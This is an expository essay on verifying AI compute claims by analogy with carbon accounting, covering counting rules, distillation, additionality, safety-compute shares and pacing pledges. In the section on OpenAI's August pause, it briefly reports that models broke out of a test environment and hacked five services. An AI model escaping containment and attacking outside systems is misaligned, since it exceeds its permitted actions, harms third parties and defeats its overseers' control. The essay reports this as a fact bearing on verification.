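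Computing capacity sometimes changes purpose partway through a year. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX has begun renting some of its computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. If the chips were equally busy before and after, a site's yearly total would not show the change. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened safeguards. Two weeks is less than 4% of a year, and the chips could have been doing other work during the pause.

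### How developers divide their compute

Published estimates mostly measure spending, because few developers report operations or chip-hours for the whole company. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training data that models generate), basic research and models that were never released. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference that year.

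Two smaller Chinese developers show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure falls to about 12% without the Hailuo family of video models, and Denain and Wu had to guess the training compute of Hailuo 02, an important member of that family. Z.ai's spending figure covers rented computing but not the hardware it owns.

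More recent figures show only how compute was split between R&D and inference. In its chip-users explorer, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute was roughly half R&D and half inference in 2025, with a higher share for R&D the year before. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or 60% and 40%, but calls these figures "somewhat speculative".

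If final training runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, they took about a twentieth of its total compute. Denain and Wu warn that shares of spending can differ from shares of FLOP. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP because they keep chips busier than experiments do. Even so, a developer that published an accurate training total for every model it released would probably leave out most of its R&D computation.

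These averages cannot replace a check on an individual operator. If a verifier assumed that the 20,000-chip cluster divided its work as OpenAI may have done in 2025, the estimate would be a twentieth of 2.5 × 10²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵, far below a limit of 10²⁶. But an owner who devoted the cluster to a single model for 146 days would reach that limit.

Company accounts are coarser still. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic's IPO filing lists that amount for the first half of 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, object that the filing omits the number of tokens the company's models processed for customers and how much of its contracted computing capacity is in use.

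A dollar also doesn't buy a fixed amount of computation. Anthropic's costs for the third quarter included $5 billion of short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. The company used to buy mostly cloud services and record the expense as the capacity became available, but it now increasingly leases equipment and spreads the cost over time. Its reported expense could therefore rise or fall from one year to the next even if the chips did the same amount of computation.

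### Why the phases of training have blurred

More detailed reports would help less if nobody could say where training begins and ends. Erben and colleagues explain that capability gains used to come mainly from a distinct pre-training phase, but that several newer techniques have weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability.

A training total leaves out "test-time" compute, which models such as OpenAI's o1 use to reason at greater length before answering. This extra computation improves the answers without changing the parameters. A model that writes synthetic data is also performing inference, perhaps months before a different model trains on that data. The counting rules need to specify whether that computation counts towards the second model. Self-play, in which a model learns by playing against itself, also relies heavily on inference-style computation, because the model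 has to play before it can learn from the result. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games this way, and the method is now emerging in language models.

Reinforcement learning on language models also mixes training and inference. The chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which is technically inference, although the purpose is to train the model. A report that divided jobs into "training" and "inference" could count most of this work as either.

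Developers also update their models often. Erben and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell a new model from a modified version of an old one, and that it is unclear what counts as a single training run when training is continuous or has many stages. The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and this rule is hard to apply if the training has no clear start.

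### Runs instead of hours

In the solar example, changing from annual to hourly matching lowered the score from 100% to 33%. Changing from annual to hourly figures for the cluster would not show what its owner uses it for. All 20,000 chips work at 40% utilisation in every hour whether the owner trains one large model, runs thousands of experiments or serves customers, so the 8,760 hourly figures are the same in each case.

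Hourly matching compares two time series, consumption and clean generation, but a compute ceiling has no second series. If F is the computation in one job, the claim concerns:

largest run = the highest value of ΣF for any connected run

A connected run here means all the jobs that build on the same parameters, so it includes both pre-training and the reinforcement learning that follows. The formula does not include the time of day. The owner could train the 10²⁶ FLOP model on half the chips in 292 days, or stop for a month in the middle, and the formula would give the same result.

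Fixed reporting periods can even hide a large run. If the 146-day run starts on 1 October, about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP fall in the first calendar year and 3.7 × 10²⁵ in the second. Someone who examined each year separately would find no run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The run is therefore probably a better unit than the hour for checking a ceiling, but it is harder to define because it depends on a rule about which jobs belong together. Developers save a model's parameters at intervals in files called checkpoints, and a record of the checkpoint from which each job started would link the jobs. Several models can also start from the same checkpoint. Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and makes two versions of it, each with a further 2 × 10²⁵. Each version has a cumulative total of 10²⁶, but the developer performed only 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Denain and Wu count the base model once,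 which is correct for a sum of spending, but a ceiling on each model's cumulative compute would have to count it in both versions. Per-model totals of this kind may therefore not add up to the company's total, even if every figure is accurate.

Hourly records would still help check claims about time, such as a promise to stop training for two weeks. They could also expose an inconsistency if two declared runs used the same chips in the same hour.

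### When a coarse total is enough

A verifier does not need run records if the operator's total capacity is too small to reach the limit. The safe calculation uses the chips' peak rates, which do not depend on what the operator says about its workloads. On 8-bit numbers, an H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 6.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so an operator with 1,600 H100s could not complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run within a year. Assuming 40% utilisation on 16-bit numbers would raise the figure to about 8,000 chips, but a verifier who relied on it would be trusting the operator not to use the chips more efficiently.

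The calculation has to cover the longest run the verifier considers plausible, because 1,600 chips could in theory pass the limit in a little over a year. It must also include any chips the operator rents elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists audits of the capacity that cloud providers supply to their customers, which could show how much the operator rents. It rates this new method as moderately effective and relatively invasive. If the limit applies to cumulative compute and the operator starts from someone else's model, the compute already used to train that model counts too, so even a small cluster could push it over the limit.

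Under these conditions, a count of chips could spare many universities and small companies from keeping detailed records for a verifier. The largest developers would still have to keep them. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, and it was using the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s.

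## Which electricity and which computation a claim may count

A compute total depends on which operations it includes, just as a clean-energy total depends on which megawatt-hours a company may claim. Energy accountants decide what counts mainly by location, which hardly matters for compute because an operation adds as much to a model's training in Iowa as in Norway. Whether an operation counts depends instead on its place in the model's history, and the published rules differ on how much of that history to include.

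### How far away a certificate may come from

The wide markets in which companies now buy certificates date from the 2015 Scope 2 guidance, which requires a certificate to come from the "same market" as the consumption. The GHG Protocol gives the European Union, and the United States with Canada, as examples. These markets can be much larger than the grid that supplies the buyer. A data centre in Virginia, for example, can claim the output of a Texan wind farm, even though most of Texas has its own grid with only weak links to its neighbours.

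The draft revision adds a deliverability rule. A certificate would count only if the plant that generated the electricity is on the buyer's grid, or on one whose power lines could carry the electricity to the buyer at the time. Checking this for every purchase would mean tracking transmission limits that change constantly, so the GHG Protocol proposes fixed regions and assumes that power can reach any buyer within them. It acknowledges that this makes the rule less accurate. A congested line inside a region may still block the power, and a buyer just outside the region may be unable to claim a plant that could supply it.

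Smaller regions would reduce the first problem. *Comments on the GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision*, by researchers at a Swiss university of applied sciences, considers regions based on bidding zones, which are areas with a single wholesale electricity price. The researchers favour more detailed location rules, which reflect congestion better and encourage developers to build where the grid needs power. They accept that the revision would make trading much more complex, but expect specialist firms to take on some of the work by pooling many customers' certificates.

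The effect on a company's figures could be large. The West Virginia data centre in the earlier example used certificates from distant wind farms to cut its market-based total to 9,000 tonnes. If none of those wind farms were in its region, the assumed residual-mix rate of 900 kg per MWh would apply to all 100,000 MWh it used. The total would rise to 90,000 tonnes, above the location-based figure of 84,000.

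The draft would also let each customer claim only a proportional share of the clean power that the law requires or the public pays for. If publicly funded dams supplied 15% of a region's electricity, a data centre there could count them towards 15% of its own use, but could not buy the shares other customers left unclaimed.

### Contracts with distant plants

One objection to requiring deliverability is that a contract records what a company paid for, and a payment can support a wind farm at any distance. Nobody can trace electricity from a plant to a customer even within one region, so a certificate from a nearby wind farm is also an accounting record. A company can support a distant plant through a virtual power purchase agreement, which typically guarantees the plant a price for its output while the company continues to draw its own electricity from the local grid. The GHG Protocol agrees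 that such contracts have helped to finance new plants and can be worthwhile even if neither the hour nor the place matches.

It answers that Scope 2 covers electricity a company both buys and uses, and the company could not have used power from a grid that doesn't reach it. The benefit of a distant contract belongs in a separate statement of avoided emissions. This is a reasonable way to define an inventory, but it doesn't show that local purchases are better for the climate. Under this definition, a company that cares mainly about its Scope 2 figure would have less reason to sign a distant contract that cuts more emissions.

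### What counts as training a model

Developers and regulators can choose among several counting rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sets out its position in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The brief lists principles for particular cases but gives no general test.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a general test for which compute to count. To assess whether a model may pose systemic risk, a developer should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For other models, only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts. The same model can therefore have two different training totals under the guidelines.

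Erben and colleagues would count only computations that directly update the final model's parameters, or that produce inputs for those updates that depend on the model's current state. This rule is narrower than their name for the approach, "inclusionary by default", suggests.

| Computation | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and exploratory runs | Leave out | Leave out if they helped only by teaching people something | Leave out |
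| Synthetic data | No rule | Count, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | Leave out if other models could use the data |
| Training of a teacher model | No rule | Leave out | Leave out |
| Reinforcement learning | No specific rule | Count, except the training of reward models | Count, including the attempts the model generates |
| Later modification | Report only the best variant in each period | Treat the developer's own changes as part of the same model | Count further updates to the parameters |
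| Merged or reused models | Add up if developers train the parts together | Add up | Add up or take the largest, depending on the technique |

The rules are most alike in excluding failed and exploratory runs. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that the final model contains no information taken explicitly from a discarded branch. Erben and colleagues compare such experiments to earlier published research, which also helps a developer without counting toward its total. This is probably the largest exclusion, since final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024.

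The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum also exclude recomputation. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again when needed, which adds operations without making the model more capable.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

The rules differ much more over synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission wants it to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the developer throws away all the results, it doesn't have to count any of the compute. A developer must therefore decide whether it rejected some samples from a successful experiment or ran an unsuccessful one. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet.

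Erben and colleagues would not count any compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. A developer can store such data and use it to train a different model, as it can with text written by people, and auditors would struggle to identify the data or work out which model produced it. They also worry about treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. They acknowledge that their recommendation fits poorly with the AI Act, whose preamble includes synthetic data generation in cumulative training compute.

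Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which policy writers at Google DeepMind co-wrote, reports that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of the model's pre-training budget. It describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case.

A rule that counted only parameter updates would miss most of the computation in some reinforcement learning. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on that move took about 10¹¹, so the updates accounted for only about 0.2% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count the search as well, because the moves it produced depended on what the model had learned so far and would have been much less useful to another model.

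It is harder to decide whether to count the compute used for reward models, the separate models that score the attempts of the model in training. The European Commission leaves out the compute used to train them. Erben and colleagues would count only the scoring if the reward model is fixed, but would also count its training if the two models improve each other as they learn. Epoch AI objects that reward models can largely determine what reinforcement learning achieves, and notes that OpenAI researchers credited them with a role in the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

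### Modified and reused models

The European Commission regards a model as beginning with its large pre-training run and treats anything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model. As a rough guide, another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties for the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission set the limit relative to the original compute because training on a fixed amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model.

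The Frontier Model Forum is more concerned with the number of reports. If several variants of one base model each pass a threshold, it would have the developer report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. In the earlier example, a base model took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and two versions each took 2 × 10²⁵ more. Under the Forum's rule, the developer would file one report of 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commission's rule treats both versions as part of the same model, but doesn't settle whether that model's total is 10²⁶ or 1.2 × 10²⁶.

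Combining existing models can produce an even larger disagreement. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The European Commission would add up the training compute of all ten, for a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten figures, 10²⁵, because they argue that the combined model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. They concede that this approach could hide a lot of computation and that regulators may need to reconsider it.

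Yet they recommend adding the training compute of separately trained models when a developer merges them by averaging their parameters, counting any shared base model once. They recommend this even though they expect merging to improve capabilities less than the added compute would suggest. It is unclear why the two techniques should have opposite rules.

The Frontier Model Forum would count a chatbot and a separate safety filter as two models, even if they form one product, unless the developer had at some point trained them jointly.

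### A small model that learns from a large one

In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a large teacher model. For each token of the training text, the teacher calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the student adjusts its parameters to match them. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone, so the student learns more from each operation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta later distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

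Suppose the teacher has 400 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. The student has 40 billion parameters and learns from the teacher's probabilities for 10 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter and token for training, and two for running a model, the three stages take:

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
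| Running the teacher for the student | 2 × (400 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) | 8.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the teacher | 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

A narrow rule, which Epoch AI describes as the usual practice in policies on compute, counts only the student's own training and gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs raises the total for the same student to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A broad rule that also includes the teacher's training gives 4.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 19 times the narrow figure.

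Erben and colleagues would report the middle figure, since they count the compute used to run a fixed teacher but not to train it. The European Commission also excludes the teacher's training, and its general test probably includes the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, because those outputs contribute to the student's capabilities.

The middle rule has a weakness. The teacher's probabilities for a fixed text don't depend on what the student has learned, so a developer could store them and train a second student on them. Erben and colleagues should then leave out the computation that produced these probabilities, by the reasoning they apply to synthetic data. They list distillation among the techniques to count, but also name it as an open problem.

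If the teacher instead wrote 10 trillion tokens of text for the student to learn from, the computation would be roughly the same. Under the rule proposed by Erben and colleagues, the total would fall to 2.4 × 10²⁴, because text is reusable. Under the European Commission's rule, it would stay at about 1.04 × 10²⁵ if the text was private, and would rise to 1.84 × 10²⁵ if the developer generated twice as much text and discarded half.

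The legal duties that apply to a student model may also depend on more than its own FLOP total. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, states that a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model behind it met the test. This fits the Commission's view that a developer's later work belongs to the same model.

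### Comparing two estimates

Once a developer knows which computation to count, it can estimate the amount from its chips and their running time (the hardware-based method) or from the model's parameters and training tokens (the parameter-based method).

Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A much larger gap suggests a mistake or an omission. In the distillation example, if the teacher ran on the same cluster as the student, the estimate from the chip logs would be about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the simple formula for the student gives 2.4 × 10²⁴. A careful reader who saw this 4.3-fold gap would ask what else the chips were doing, but the gap is smaller than the tenfold one that Erben and colleagues treat as evidence of non-compliance.

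Comparing a calculated FLOP count with the chip logs can also catch an error in the inputs. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters that was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all, which took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Someone who entered the size of the dataset but forgot the repetitions would get about 10²¹ FLOP, far below the figure from the chip logs. Counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model would make the result too high, since only the active parameters are used for a given token.

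The comparison works only if the estimates are independent. Developers often calculate utilisation by using the model's design to work out how many operations per second its token throughput required, then dividing by the chips' peak rate. Multiplying that utilisation by the peak rate and the time gives back the parameter-based estimate, so the two will agree even if the parameter count is wrong. A utilisation figure from the chips' performance counters would be a better check, though it may include recomputation that the counting rules leave out.

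The Frontier Model Forum considers the design-based calculation more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues mostly recommend hardware measurements to regulators, because they are simple, work for any training technique and reveal less about a developer's methods. But chip logs can't separate the computation that counts from other computation on the same hardware, and they omit anything that ran elsewhere. If the student's developer bought the teacher's outputs from another company, it wouldn't have the chip logs and often wouldn't know the teacher's parameter count.

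Erben and colleagues suggest averaging the two estimates to get the final figure, using a geometric mean in their main text and a harmonic mean in their annex. The choice of mean matters little when the estimates differ by a typical amount, but for estimates of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, the geometric mean is 3.2 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean is 1.8 × 10²⁵. When estimates differ that much, one is probably wrong, and finding the error would be more useful than averaging them.

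### Reasons to count less

A broad rule counts the same computation in several models' totals. If ten students learned from the teacher in the example, each from its own set of outputs, the developer would have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in all. Under the broad rule, the eleven models' totals would add up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because each would include the teacher's training.

Carbon accounting already allows similar double counting. A power station's Scope 1 emissions appear again in its customers' Scope 2, and the figures remain useful as long as nobody adds them together. A compute report could likewise use separate lines for the compute used to train the student model, generate the teacher model's outputs and train the teacher. Readers could then apply whichever counting rule suited their purpose.

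A broad rule would also take more work to follow, and sometimes developers could not follow it. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a dataset that researchers produced with 17 models, many of them from companies that had not disclosed their training compute. Anyone who trained on it would have to guess most of the upstream total. To limit the burden, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute. The Frontier Model Forum accepts simplifications that change the total by less than 5%.

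The exemption can cover important techniques. Erben and colleagues estimate that the Allen Institute for AI used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to fine-tune its 405-billion-parameter Tülu model on people's preferences. The base model had taken roughly 80,000 times as much. Erben and colleagues would normally exempt such a small amount but would let a regulator ask for it, because techniques that use little compute can greatly improve particular abilities.

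Perhaps the best argument against counting ever more kinds of computation is that compute is only weakly linked to capability. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, which it was probably based on. Epoch AI estimates that o1's extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference. Some of the gain also came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering. One FLOP of reasoning training evidently added far more capability than one FLOP of pre-training, so a total that treats them alike is a poor measure of what the model can do.

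The same evidence is also an argument against narrow rules. Epoch AI warns that if developers rely more on distillation, synthetic data and reward models, a compute total that excludes these will account for less and less of a model's capability. Including them would make the total more complete, but nobody yet knows how much each contributes or how they interact. Erben and colleagues likewise found no reliable way to convert a teacher model's training compute into a share of its student's abilities.

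## Additionality: whether a claim reflects a real change

Counting rules can establish how much computation a company used for a model or for safety research, but not whether the company's promise changed that amount. Energy researchers call this kind of effect additionality, and they consider a purchase additional if it causes something that would not otherwise have happened.

### Two kinds of carbon account

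*Assessment of Studies on US Hydrogen Tax Credits* (Spees, Lam and Viswanathan, 2024), a review by the consultancy Brattle for the GHG Protocol, distinguishes two meanings of "additional". The word can describe a wind farm that nobody would have built without the purchase, or a purchase that leaves total emissions lower than they would otherwise have been. The second test is stricter, because a company can get a wind farm built and still change emissions very little if another developer then cancels a similar one. Some people also call any new plant "additional", although developers build many without help from corporate buyers.

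Under the stricter test, the effect of a purchase is a difference:

effect = emissions with the purchase − emissions without it

Anyone with good data can calculate the first term once the year is over, but the second is a counterfactual and has to be estimated.

The GHG Protocol deals with this by keeping two kinds of account separate. Inventory (or attributional) accounting assigns each company a share of the emissions that occurred. Project (or consequential) accounting estimates how one action changed the total. The GHG Protocol's *Inventory and Project Accounting* illustrates the difference with rooftop solar panels. Suppose a company uses 1,000 MWh a year on a grid that averages 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, then installs panels that generate 200 MWh. Its inventory falls from 400 tonnes to 320, regardless of which power stations ran less because of the panels. For the project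 account, the company has to estimate which ones did. If they were gas plants that emit 0.5 tonnes per MWh, the panels avoided 100 tonnes. If the grid already had more midday solar power than it could use, the panels avoided almost nothing.

The GHG Protocol keeps avoided emissions out of inventories. Direct emissions in complete inventories add up to a region's real total, but they would not if companies could deduct estimates of emissions they might have prevented elsewhere.

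Companies set their climate targets in terms of inventories, though, and people read a falling inventory as a sign of real cuts. Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022) tested this reading in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*. They studied companies whose targets the Science Based Targets initiative had approved. Between 2015 and 2019, the companies' combined Scope 2 emissions fell fast enough to fit a 1.5 °C limit on warming. Without the reductions from certificates, the trend no longer fitted that limit and only barely fitted a limit of "well below 2 °C". If companies kept using certificates in the same way, 42% of the Scope 2 cuts they had promised would not be real. The researchers treated certificates as adding no clean generation, which is probably fair for cheap certificates from existing plants, and too harsh wherever the income helped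 a developer build a new one.

### Hydrogen and the missing wind farm

The most detailed evidence on additionality comes from a debate about an American tax credit for hydrogen. Electrolysers use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the credit pays up to $3 for each kilogram of hydrogen with life-cycle emissions below 0.45 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent. It pays less for hydrogen with higher emissions and nothing above 4 kg. An electrolyser on the grid can qualify by buying clean electricity to match its consumption, so the matching rules determine who gets the credit.

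A mistake about additionality is expensive here because electrolysis uses so much power. Making a kilogram of hydrogen from natural gas, the usual method, emits about 10 kg of carbon dioxide. Making it with electricity from an efficient gas plant emits about 20 kg. Let *a* be the additional share of the electrolyser's clean electricity, and suppose gas plants make up for the rest. Leaving aside differences in timing:

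emissions per kg of hydrogen = 20 × (1 − a)

If half of the purchased wind power is additional, making the hydrogen causes as much emissions as making ordinary hydrogen. At least 80% of the power must be additional to justify any credit, and almost 98% to justify the full amount. An inventory that counted every purchased megawatt-hour as clean would show zero emissions regardless of how much of the power was additional.

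Ricks, Xu and Jenkins (2023), who also worked on the Princeton study of corporate buyers, modelled the western United States in 2030 with and without a large electrolyser. According to Johnsen, Mitridati and colleagues (2025), in *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty*, Ricks and colleagues found that hydrogen made under annual matching was consistently dirtier than hydrogen made from natural gas. Hourly matching could bring emissions close to zero where competition for renewable power was fairly low. As in the study of corporate buyers, much of the purchased clean power would have been on the grid anyway.

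E3 reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a study for the American Council on Renewable Energy, a non-profit that promotes clean energy. In many of its scenarios, annual matching kept emissions close to zero, and hourly matching cost between $0.35 and $3.76 more per kilogram. Spees and colleagues consider the low end more plausible, because E3 left out batteries and included some portfolios that no sensible developer would choose, such as solar alone in the northern Midwest.

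E3 held the rest of the grid's power stations fixed and assumed that every wind or solar farm the hydrogen producer paid for was additional, which sets *a* to 1 in the formula. It also rejected certificates from hours when the grid had more renewable power than it could use, up to a quarter of the year in one scenario. This exclusion made its annual rule stricter than the one companies follow now.

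Giovanniello and colleagues (2024), at MIT, tested both assumptions in the same model, for Texas and Florida. In one version, hydrogen producers competed with everyone else for new wind and solar farms. Annual matching then led to high emissions, in some cases as high as those from making hydrogen out of natural gas. In the other version, the researchers first worked out which plants developers would build without any hydrogen, kept all of those, and added the hydrogen producers' plants. Emissions then stayed below the tax credit's limit even with annual matching. Because the model was the same in both versions, this is strong evidence that the earlier studies disagreed mainly because they assumed different things about what other developers would do.

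Neither assumption is right everywhere. If a binding law requires a rising share of clean power on the rest of the grid, utilities have to replace any wind farm that the hydrogen producer takes. Under such a law, annual matching in the competitive version of the MIT model gave low or even negative emissions. If developers can't build wind and solar farms fast enough, hourly matching can make matters worse, because the hydrogen producer then takes even more of a limited supply. Zeyen and colleagues (2024) found that annual or monthly matching could avoid large increases in emissions, depending on the other power stations on the grid and how easily the electrolyser could change its hours. With cheap hydrogen storage, hourly matching cost only 7–8% more than monthly matching.

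Langer and colleagues (2024) reviewed these studies and extended the question to any large user of electricity. According to Johnsen and colleagues' summary, the review found that annual matching can't guarantee lower emissions, because buyers may take certificates from plants that would have been built anyway, while hourly matching reduced emissions significantly across the studies. Spees and colleagues are more cautious about the cause of that reduction, because hourly buyers in the Princeton model had to purchase between 1.5 and 3 times as much clean electricity as they used, and the surplus displaced fossil power on the rest of the grid. None of the studies compared hourly and annual matching with equal amounts of clean electricity, so some of the benefit may come from buying more of it.

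The models also assume that hydrogen producers know in advance how much wind there will be. Johnsen and colleagues simulated an electrolyser in western Denmark that has to bid for electricity a day ahead. When its owner accounted for uncertainty in the wind forecast, profits rose by about 4%, but more of the electrolyser's consumption exceeded the wind power actually generated. A profit-maximising owner may therefore match consumption to wind power less closely than the models suggest.

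### Rules that stand in for a counterfactual

Ricks and colleagues accept that a full test of additionality would be "difficult if not impossible to enforce", since nobody can check what a developer would have built otherwise. They suggest looking at prices instead. A certificate that sells for almost nothing adds very little to a wind farm's income, so it can hardly be the reason anyone built it.

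The US Treasury also settled for substitutes. Under its final rules of January 2025, the clean power must come from the same region as the electrolyser and generally from a plant that began operating no more than three years before it. Annual matching is enough until the end of 2029, after which matching must be hourly. The rules make exceptions for some existing nuclear power at risk of closure and for states with strict enough climate laws, which at the time meant California and Washington. The state exception fits the modelling, because a binding law forces somebody to replace the clean power that the electrolyser uses. In July 2025 Congress shortened the life of the credit, so a hydrogen plant now qualifies only if its construction begins before 2028.

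A rule based on a plant's age is easy to check but often wrong about additionality. A new solar farm in Texas may have been profitable without a hydrogen producer buying its power, and an old reactor may be about to close unless someone pays extra for its output.

### Which compute claims need a baseline

The energy researchers do not discuss computation, but the distinction between the two kinds of account helps sort claims about compute. A verifier can check an amount, a ceiling or an absence without a counterfactual. Given complete records, for example, it can decide whether a developer carried out a run above 10²⁶ FLOP without guessing what the developer would have done under other rules. The verifier does need a counterfactual to judge whether a limit changed anything. A university that promises never to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP will almost certainly keep its word, but it would have stayed within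 that limit without the promise.

A safety share can work either way. "Six per cent of our research computing went to safety" is an attributional statement, which a verifier can check against logs and a definition. "We have stepped up our safety research" is a claim about change. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and raises its reported safety share from 5% to 15%:

| What the developer does | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
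|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| Moves 10 units from capability research | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Moves 10 units from customers | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Relabels 10 units of existing work as safety | 50 | 15 | 35 |

A developer that relabels existing work as safety research reports the same figures as one that gives up capability research. Relabelling is easy because much work serves both safety and capability. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell.

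Even if all the extra safety work is real, its effect depends on what the developer gave up to do it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute to safety from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time to prepare, while moving it from customers leaves the arrival dates unchanged. In the baseline case, taking compute from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and the best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These probabilities depend on assumed inputs and shouldn't be taken as forecasts, but the model shows why developers that report the share of compute they use for safety should also report figures for all their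 other uses.

A slowdown can only be measured against a baseline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls on developers to improve their models more slowly and adds that "progress will still seem fast". An outsider who saw rapid progress next year could not tell whether Anthropic had slowed down from an even faster pace. Training compute is not a reliable guide either, as its drop from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 showed.

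Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers publish how they divide their computing, for example every two weeks. In their illustration, capability research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it. But the company's total compute keeps growing. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the equivalent growth for OpenAI at threefold. If a company's compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, 20% of the new total would pass 66% of the old one in about ten months. The company would then be doing more capability research than before it slowed down, though less than if it had kept the share at 66%. A pacing agreement would have to specify whether capability research is compared with its earlier level or with the level it would have reached without pacing.

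### A pause in August

OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training in 2026 is an example of the problem. It followed an incident in July in which the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause, while smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products continued.

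OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost", which would be good evidence of a real sacrifice if outsiders could see the figures. To check this, they would need the training schedule from before the incident and a record of what the chips were used for instead. If engineers had to rebuild the test environments before the big runs could safely start, the runs might have been late even without a decision to pause. If the chips went to other research, the pause may have changed the order of the work more than the amount.

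OpenAI had also already promised something similar. It judged that Astra, then an unreleased model, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its safety policy committed it to pausing development at that level. The pause is a change compared with a company that had no such policy, but not an extra concession compared with one that keeps its promises. Wind farms that a law already requires are treated similarly, since they add nothing beyond the law but do show that someone is obeying it.

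### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

The best-known pledge to devote a share of compute to safety research dates from July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to the problem over four years.

OpenAI's 20% pledge applies to the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the amount doesn't grow with the company. "Secured" might mean only chips already in use, or also chips under contract for later delivery. The pledge also doesn't include a schedule. According to a source in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or perhaps 1% or 2% in each of the first three and most of the rest at the end.

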